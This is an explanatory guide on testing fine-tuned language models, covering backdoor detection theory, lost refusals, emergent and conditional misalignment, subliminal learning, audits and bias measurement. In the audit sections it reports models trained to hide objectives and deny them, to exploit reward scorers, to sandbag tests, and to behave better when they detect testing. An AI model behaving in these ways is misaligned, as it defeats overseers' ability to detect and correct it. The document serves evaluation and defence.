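Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task. Their defender doesn't have to judge a whole model, only whether one particular input is a trigger. They set it up as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

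1. The attacker chooses an original function f and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f* that differs from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with 50% probability, and has to say which.

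The result depends on ε and on the VC dimension d, which measures how complex the available functions are. This dimension is the largest number of inputs for which those functions can produce every possible combination of answers. For rules of the form "is x at least t?", d is 1, because no such rule gives yes for 3 and no for 5.

With unlimited computing power, the best defender's chance of winning is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, and never below the 50% that guessing gives. With d = 1,000, the limits are:

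| Share of inputs changed (ε) | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

Rarer backdoors are harder to find by random testing but easier to catch here, because this defender already has the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million, the defender collects the suspect function's outputs on 200,000 random inputs, which probably include none of the changed ones. A function learned from those outputs predicts the original function's output on the suspicious input, with an error rate of at most 1,000/200,000, or 0.5%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

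This method takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient method can learn the functions from examples. But if the functions include all programs of moderate size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The second result assumes that an attacker can obfuscate programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave the same.

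The defender can sometimes do better by examining how the function reached its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Changing a tree's answer on very few inputs requires a long series of tests, so the defender can flag inputs that reach an unusually deep branch.

### What follows for language models

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can catch every backdoor in every possible model. This result has limited practical relevance for a buyer, because none of the practical white-box constructions covers an ordinary fine-tuned language model.

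Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in language models. Bogdanov and colleagues say that this is far from practical and that even the clean models in the proof have to contain obfuscated programs. Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Kaneko classes their result as a backdoor that a tester can't activate, rather than one that leaves the weights looking normal.

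The signature construction is a more direct concern for a model available only through a company's servers. The 2022 proof covers classifiers, but a similar signature check could presumably switch a language model to a different answer. Good results from queries alone therefore can't rule out a backdoor planted by whoever built the model.

The defence bound gives little reassurance for large models. If a 7-billion-parameter model had a VC dimension of 7 billion, the bound would guarantee better results than guessing only for backdoors that affected fewer than about one input in 210 billion. The bound also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, but a real attacker can choose it deliberately.

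Researchers don't yet know whether an attacker can practically hide a backdoor in a full-size language model's weights, or whether a backdoor trained in with poisoned data must leave a trace that a buyer can detect without examples of the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest seeking defences that don't depend on detection. One is to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, which disrupts triggers that rely on very small changes. Averaging fails if the attacker can make larger changes without anyone noticing, and it is less clear how to apply it to text, where changing a single word can change the meaning.

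## Testing a fine-tuned model for lost safeguards and harmful behaviour

No scanner can rule out a well-hidden backdoor, but ordinary test prompts can reveal much of what goes wrong in fine-tuning. For example, a fine-tuned model may refuse fewer dangerous requests than its base model, or lie more often.

### Running the same prompts on both models

The basic test compares how often the two models do something unwanted:

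1. Choose prompts for each behaviour: dangerous requests to test refusals, situations that tempt a model to lie, and programming tasks to test for insecure code. Include harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.
2. Run the prompts on both models with the same system prompt and the same settings for generating text.
3. Use the same grader for all the answers. This is usually another language model, but for code it can be a program that finds security weaknesses, such as CodeQL.
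4. Compare the two models' rates separately for each behaviour.

The settings have to match because they affect the result. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo with four prompt set-ups, and its rate of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 5.5%. A tester who used a different system prompt for each model could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of fine-tuning.

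How to score a refusal depends on the test. Refusing a dangerous request counts as a pass. In a test of factual accuracy, a refusal gives the grader nothing to check, so it should be left out of the error rate. A model that refuses 50 of 100 factual questions and gets 10 of the others wrong has an error rate of 20%, not 10%.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) follows these rules in EMERGE, a set of 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, dangerous content and discrimination. It uses two graders from different companies and discards incoherent answers. It also tests reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, because errors from a model that has become less capable can look like dishonesty.

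To compare behaviours, EMERGE divides each increase by the largest increase possible. With r as the base model's rate and r′ as the fine-tuned model's:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 2% to 22% and a rise from 60% to 80% are both 20 percentage points, but the first gives a shift of 0.20 and the second gives 0.50. This matters for deception, where the base models in the study already had rates of 46–70%. A buyer should also look at the raw rates.

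### Putting a confidence interval on the difference

Suppose a tester sends 400 dangerous requests to both models. The base model complies with 12 of them (3%) and the fine-tuned model with 30 (7.5%), a rise of 4.5 percentage points. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the fine-tuned model complied, c the number on which only the base model did, and n the total. A 95% confidence interval is then approximately:

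(b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If b is 22 and c is 4, the margin is 2.5 points, so the interval runs from 2.0 to 7.0 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the rise. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give a wider interval, from 1.4 to 7.6 points, because it ignores that some prompts are harder than others for both models. With 100 prompts and the same proportions, the margin would double and the interval would include zero.

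The formula is unreliable if the models differ on only a few prompts. If neither model complies with any of 300 requests, the formula gives a margin of zero, but either model could still have a true compliance rate of about 1%.

It also assumes one answer per prompt. Domingues and colleagues sampled ten answers to each open-ended prompt, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. They therefore used a bootstrap, which draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. They did this 300 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

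### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues showed why even a model fine-tuned on harmless data needs this test. They wrote 330 harmful requests based on Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses, then fine-tuned two models on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to the harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that received the most harmful grade.

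| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, even the wider interval for unrelated samples is about 21 to 32 points. Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. After training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer 92% of the time. Ten examples that passed every moderation filter the researchers tried had nearly the same effect, so a training set that looks clean is weak evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

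The damage varied by category, and requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected, so a buyer should check each category that matters to them. The study used 30 prompts per category, which is enough to detect a large change but not a small one, because the margin of error on a single rate can reach 18 points.

Both models are old, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones. A 2025 study by Rim and colleagues found a smaller increase, about 6.5%, after harmless fine-tuning of models with a standard design. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage in the 2023 experiments, and a model card may not list the step size or batch size.

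### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure solutions. The users in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

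The researchers also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither control showed the effect, which suggests that the cause was something about giving users insecure code without telling them, not the code alone.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

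Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with other kinds of training data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, so skimming the training data could miss the problem.

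Later studies disagree about how common the problem is. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each of 12 open models on insecure code twice, using different random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned both times. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible.

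Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between a model's size and its average shift, which ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral's shift may partly reflect lost ability, because its scores on ordinary tests fell by almost 7 points. Qwen's near-zero shift may not mean that it is robust, since the adapters left much of its unusual design unchanged.

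The two studies conflict less than they seem to. None of the eight models in EMERGE had more than 70 billion parameters, and those trained on insecure code scored zero on Betley's eight questions, much as Schreiber and Goldstein would predict. Most of the large shifts came from other datasets. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports, for example, that Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to about 41% after training on risky financial advice. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a small model is immune.

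A single score can also miss an important change. The models trained on insecure code in EMERGE scored zero on Betley's questions but had a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% had shifts that differed by more than 0.20 for at least one behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of seven cases, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the improvement on the task. An organisation that downloads a finished model can't stop training early, but one that commissions a fine-tune can ask the supplier to save copies during training and test each one.

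### Misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

Standard questions can miss emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the eight standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate with only 20% insecure code was 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1.

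The context that triggers misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. The researchers also trained models on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes containing something poisonous and the rest harmless. The GPT-4o version never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. This works much like a backdoor, but it can arise without anyone intending it.

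Further training on harmless examples seems to correct a misaligned model's answers to general questions, but not necessarily its answers to prompts close to the original training data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the code the model had trained on.

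A tester should therefore write some prompts in the style of the fine-tune's training data. For a model trained on hospital discharge letters, that means asking general questions in a medical setting and requesting the answers as letters. EMERGE leaves out test items on the same subject as the training data, because it measures how far misbehaviour spreads beyond that subject. A buyer should include such items, since they are probably closest to what the model will do once deployed.

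A widely used model may have a problem of this kind. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned a subject that is politically sensitive in China, even though the subject was irrelevant to the programming task. Somebody could have planted this behaviour, but it could also be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line on certain subjects, as with the fish recipes. The extra details may also have distracted the model.

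A tester could separate some of these explanations by adding other irrelevant details of the same length to the prompt, including topics that are sensitive in other countries. If they all increase the rate of insecure code, distraction is the most likely cause. If only the topics sensitive in China do, someone may have planted the behaviour, or it may be a side effect of training. The rates alone aren't enough to tell which, but the practical problem is the same for someone who needs secure code.

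### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Many fine-tunes learn from text that another model wrote. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that such text can pass on a trait without mentioning it, an effect they had first reported in 2025 and named subliminal learning. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
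2. Have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the numbers.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% to more than 60%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change.

Misalignment spread in the same way. When the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code, a student trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the controls, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained instead on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

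The effect nearly always required the teacher and student to share a base model. A theorem in the paper helps explain why. If both start from the same weights and the teacher has moved a small step away from them, a small training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs can't move the student in the opposite direction, whatever the outputs are about. The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect after ordinary training.

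By this rule, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B should be at low risk of subliminal learning because its teacher wasn't a Qwen model. It could still pick up anything visible in the teacher's answers. The rule may also have exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues that found transfer between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

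*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning is fragile. In experiments on open models, the effect was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks, weaker at very low or high ranks, and absent after full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen student named the wolf 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but only 13% with no system prompt and 20% with one that called it ChatGPT. The untrained model named the wolf 9% of the time.

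The title may be an overstatement. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. They also found the effect in a small image classifier. But many fine-tunes on Hugging Face are adapters, so a buyer may well encounter the conditions in which Nief and colleagues did find the effect.

More realistic text gives mixed results. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student and one didn't pass at all. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) repeated the process over several generations of students and found that traits mostly faded or held steady.

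A buyer can't rule out this kind of transfer by reading the training data, since the signal isn't in the meaning of the text. The buyer can ask which model wrote the data, test that model too if it shares a base model with the fine-tuned one, and run the tests with the system prompt that will be used in deployment.

### Testing the version that will run

The same reasoning applies to every other change made between testing and deployment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists quantisation, merging and pruning (removing some of the weights) among the changes known to impair a model's safety. Some of these changes can also activate planted behaviour. Researchers have built models that misbehave only after quantisation, and others that do so only after further fine-tuning.

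The tester needs to load and test the exact copy of the model that the organisation will run, with its adapter, chat template and system prompt, and repeat the tests after any later training.

If the deployed copy is quantised, it helps to compare it with both the full-precision fine-tune and the base model. For example, if the base model complies with 2% of dangerous requests, the full-precision fine-tune with 3%, and its 4-bit copy with 9%, most of the increase comes from quantisation. The buyer could try a different quantisation method or more bits per weight before rejecting the fine-tune, but should first check whether quantising the base model causes a similar increase. If it doesn't, the fine-tune is more suspect.

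Publishers rarely do this testing for the buyer. Casper and colleagues found that technical reports for most leading open models omit any test of how the model behaves after someone modifies it. They knew of only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had tested harmful fine-tuning before release.

### Audits by people and AI agents

Before-and-after tests measure only the behaviours somebody thought to include. In an audit, investigators start without a list of behaviours to test and try to work out what is wrong with the model.

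In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. In a separate exercise that year, Taylor and colleagues found that access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Some models can recognise a test and behave better during it, so good behaviour in an audit is weaker evidence than the same behaviour in normal use.

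Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and taught every model not to admit to its behaviour.

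The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the suspect to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up varied conversations in which the suspect writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
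| A second model writes varied openings for the suspect's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the suspect's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need little more than control over the text the model receives. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, so the tools' advantage came from the variety of their inputs. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with some models but not others. These results don't contradict the 2025 exercise, because none of the agent's tools gave it the training data.

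Some tools made the results worse by giving the agent false leads. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

How the models were trained strongly affected how easy they were to audit. The agent did best, succeeding 51% of the time on average, with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. It did worst, succeeding 22% of the time, with models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind. With those models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. An attacker would presumably choose the training that makes a model harder to audit.

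Repeating the audit helps less than it would if runs were independent, because runs on the same model tend to fail together. Five independent runs, each with a 22% chance of success, would find the behaviour about 71% of the time. In one set of models, however, the agent with ordinary chat detected a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs, while with each of two of the best tools it did so in 15.

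Each run also produces up to ten guesses, most of them wrong. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a clean model. The tester can check a guess by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. For example, one planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The tester would send both models the same flawed draft, with and without a line saying that the writer works at Anthropic. If only the fine-tuned model's criticism disappears when the line is included, the guess was probably right.

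## Testing a fine-tuned model for bias

The most direct way to test for bias is also to send the model two inputs that differ in one detail, such as the draft with and without a line about the writer's employer. But "bias" can mean several faults, and a model can have one without the others.

| Kind of bias | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | The model recommends men for interview more often than equally qualified women | Selection rates on paired inputs |
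| Stereotyped association | With no evidence either way, it assumes the older of two people is bad with computers | Association tests, or questions with ambiguous and clear contexts |
| Political slant | It repeats one government's claims uncritically but questions another's | Matched political questions, in every language the users speak |
| Planted bias | It turns down one group of applicants, but only for jobs at a particular company | Paired inputs repeated under many conditions |

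A model that associates nursing with women may still treat male and female applicants equally, so a good result on one measurement is weak evidence about the others. Each measurement also needs a comparison with the base model, as in tests for lost safeguards. If the base model has the same bias, other fine-tunes of it probably do too, so the buyer may need a different base model. Otherwise, a different fine-tune of the same base model may be enough.

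### Association tests on embeddings

A model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, and words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used this to create the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model associates technical jobs with men and caring jobs with women. For each job word w, the tester calculates:

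s(w) = average cos(w, male words) − average cos(w, female words)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The effect size d then compares the technical jobs, X, with the caring jobs, Y:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the job words

If "engineer" and "programmer" score 0.10 and 0.06, while "nurse" and "carer" score −0.02 and −0.06, the two pairs have means of 0.08 and −0.04. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.073, so d is 0.12/0.073, or about 1.6. A d of 0 means no difference between the pairs, and d can't exceed 2. A real test would use more than four words.

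WEAT takes little compute but is a poor guide to what a model will do. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) cites several studies that found little correlation between measures of this kind and bias in practical tasks. WEAT can also miss everything an adapter changed. Most adapters don't change the embedding table, so d would be identical for the base model and the fine-tuned model even if their decisions were very different.

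A tester who has both the fine-tuned model and a reference model can instead compare their internal activity in later layers. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) found that the shift in this activity was related to the change in bias scores after both full and adapter-based fine-tuning. The comparison could help a buyer decide which models to test more thoroughly, but the buyer still has to examine the models' answers.

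### Questions with ambiguous and clear contexts

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks information. A question might describe a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, then ask which of them found the phone difficult. In the ambiguous version, the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The clear version adds a sentence that shows who had difficulty, and the answer may match the stereotype or contradict it.

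The score counts only answers that name a person:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the model favours neither the stereotype nor its opposite. For ambiguous questions, BBQ multiplies this by the error rate, so that a model that rarely guesses gets a score close to zero:

ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × s

The table gives invented results for 100 ambiguous questions.

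| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Can't be determined" (correct) | 80 | 40 |
| Names the stereotyped person | 15 | 39 |
| Names the other person | 5 | 21 |
| s | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Ambiguous score | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The fine-tuned model's guesses follow the stereotype less closely, but it guesses three times as often, so its score on ambiguous questions is worse. A buyer should look at both how often the model guesses and how closely its guesses follow the stereotype, because the two problems may need different remedies.

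BBQ's clear questions catch a model that always answers "can't be determined". Such a model would get a perfect score on the ambiguous questions and fail every clear one. Hua and colleagues used only the ambiguous questions, so their BBQ results can't show whether a model is fair or gives that answer to everything.

The result also depends on how the tester reads the answer. Hua's team took each model's answer to be the option to which it gave the highest probability per token, instead of letting the model write one. By this measure, the models gave almost no probability to "can't be determined". They might have chosen it more often in ordinary conversation, so a tester should use the same method for both models, preferably one close to how people will use them.

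### Pairs that differ only in a name

For a model that will make or influence decisions, the tester writes pairs of applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. If p₁ is the selection rate for one group and p₂ the rate for the other, there are two common ways to compare them:

difference = p₁ − p₂

ratio = lower rate / higher rate

Selection rates of 50% and 45% differ by 5 percentage points and have a ratio of 0.90. Rates of 4% and 2% differ by only 2 points, but their ratio is 0.50, so one group is half as likely to be selected. Under a common rule of thumb in US hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The ratio is more informative than the difference when few people are selected, but a handful of decisions can then change it a lot.

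Some employers have to run tests like these. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

If the model compares two applicants directly, the tester also has to control for any preference for the applicant presented first. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models, ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the résumés, and averaged the results. It used anonymised résumés with cultural markers, because removing the name doesn't remove every clue to a person's background.

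### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the tester wants to detect a gap between selection rates of 50% and 45%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap, and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if there is one (80% power). If the two groups contain unrelated applicants, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With these rates, n is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 per group.

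Pairing usually reduces this number, because both versions of an application have the same qualifications. Only pairs that get different decisions are informative. If f is the share of such pairs and g is the gap, the number of pairs needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − g²) / g²

| Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|
| 50% (what unrelated applicants would give) | 1,560 |
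| 15% | 463 |
| 7% | 212 |

In the largest hiring audit described below, about 2% to 15% of pairs got different decisions, so pairing saves a lot of work. Detecting small gaps still takes a large test. If 5% of pairs got different decisions, detecting a gap of half a percentage point would take about 15,700 pairs.

Checking whether fine-tuning changed the gap takes more cases than measuring the gap in one model, because the base model's gap is also uncertain. Detecting a 5-point change takes about 3,100 cases in each of four groups (two per model) if the applicants in different groups are unrelated. Running the same pairs through both models reduces this number. Sending a model the same application again doesn't help if its settings make it give the same answer every time.

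### Hiring tests with realistic details

A large test can still miss a bias if its prompts are too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real IT résumés with names that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture, the racial gap in interview rates for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points.

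GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude also became biased, but it depended on the exact combination of details:

| Prompt | Racial gap |
|---|---|
| Simple, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
| With details about Meta, yes-or-no answer | 6–9 points |
| With details about Meta, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, plus an instruction to accept only the top 10% | The gap returned |

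The gaps consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Meta's description of its culture mentions diversity, but removing those phrases made little difference.

Reading the models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names didn't eliminate the bias, because models also favoured applicants who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black university.

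An organisation that has the weights can try to remove such a bias while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks found a direction u in the model's internal activity v that distinguishes the two groups, and moved every input to the midpoint b along it:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, including those with university affiliations, though it lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by almost 4 points. The researchers had derived the directions from different data, so the result also suggests that the university affiliations affected decisions partly by signalling race. Their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, so the same gaps may not appear in a real hiring system.

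*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used simpler prompts but far more of them, running 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants through each of 14 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.1 points, more than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with large US employers. None of the later models significantly favoured White applicants, and nine favoured Black applicants by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini had no measurable racial or gender gap.

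The two studies agree fairly well, since Karvonen and Marks would have called most of the gaps Gao's team measured minimal. Gao's team attributes the reversal to changes in how developers train their models, but they didn't test this, and only one of their models was from 2023. The direction of a gap is hard to predict, so a buyer should use a test that can detect bias in favour of either group.

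### What fine-tuning and adapters change

Fine-tuning can increase bias even when its purpose is to reduce it. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trained adapters for two models, each aimed at the five fictional personas for which that model had shown the most cultural bias. The bias fell for all five personas in Bielik-11B, by 17% on average, but rose for four of the five in Qwen3-4B, by 14% on average. With so few personas, the rise wasn't statistically significant. Some of Bielik's improvement may be regression to the mean, because the highest of a set of noisy scores tend to fall when measured again.

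An adapter's small size doesn't prevent it from adding bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a common way to make models more helpful. The training amplified a gender-coded preference to a rate of about 0.96 with full fine-tuning and 0.95 with an adapter, though the adapter needed training steps ten times as large. This was a single run on a very small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

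*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) found that adapters for specialist subjects barely changed BBQ results, by at most 0.02 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.03 for Llama 3.2 1B. But the test used only the first 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 0.10, and the paper presents the results as a rough indication. Detecting a 5-point change would take about 300 questions by the formula for pairs, if the two models disagreed on 10% of them. Using the first 100 is also risky if a benchmark groups its questions by subject, because they may all concern the same kind of stereotype.

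Fine-tuning can also affect bias when the training data seems unrelated to it. In EMERGE, models became more discriminatory after training on insecure code. A buyer therefore can't predict a fine-tuned model's bias from the subject of its training data or the publisher's intentions.

### What quantisation changes

Hua and colleagues made five quantised copies of each of 10 models and compared them with the originals on 13 sets of bias questions. About 11% of the overall bias scores changed significantly, after a correction for the number of tests. Increases and decreases were equally common, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether quantisation makes models more biased.

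On the BBQ bias benchmark, 13–14% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, while the overall score stayed about the same. For example, if 70 of 1,000 answers become biased and another 70 become unbiased, the total doesn't change, but an applicant affected by one of those answers still gets a different result.

Changes for different groups can also cancel out in the average. Across the quantised copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10% while those about men rose by 7%. The largest changes in a single copy were a 14% fall for short people and a 19% rise for men, in two different models. A buyer should therefore compare scores for each group as well as the average, although scores based on fewer questions are less reliable.

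Uncertain answers were much more likely to change than confident ones. About 2% of the 8-bit copies' scores changed significantly, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were no more stable than small ones, at least up to 14 billion parameters. If memory allows, 8-bit quantisation is the safer choice, but the deployed copy still needs testing.

### Political slant in Chinese and American models

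A test for political slant has to define which claims count as slanted. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested whether models repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American models tested. iHLS reports that the test used 190 questions, that the pattern held in English and Chinese, and that NIST called the results preliminary.

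CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but other researchers have found similar differences. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2026 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in which researchers asked nine models 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30–60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%. A test about the Chinese Communist Party can't show how often a model repeats another government's misleading claims, so a tester would need comparable questions about other countries to measure that.

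The language of the question can change the result, so testing only in English can miss bias. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, NIST reported heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. American models can have a milder version of this problem. *Multi-part case study on China’s media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

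A fine-tuned model also needs its own test, because its slant may differ from the original's. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. Rejecting every model with Chinese ancestry could therefore rule out some that would pass, but a publisher's claim to have removed the censorship may be wrong.

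### US procurement rules and the dispute over neutrality

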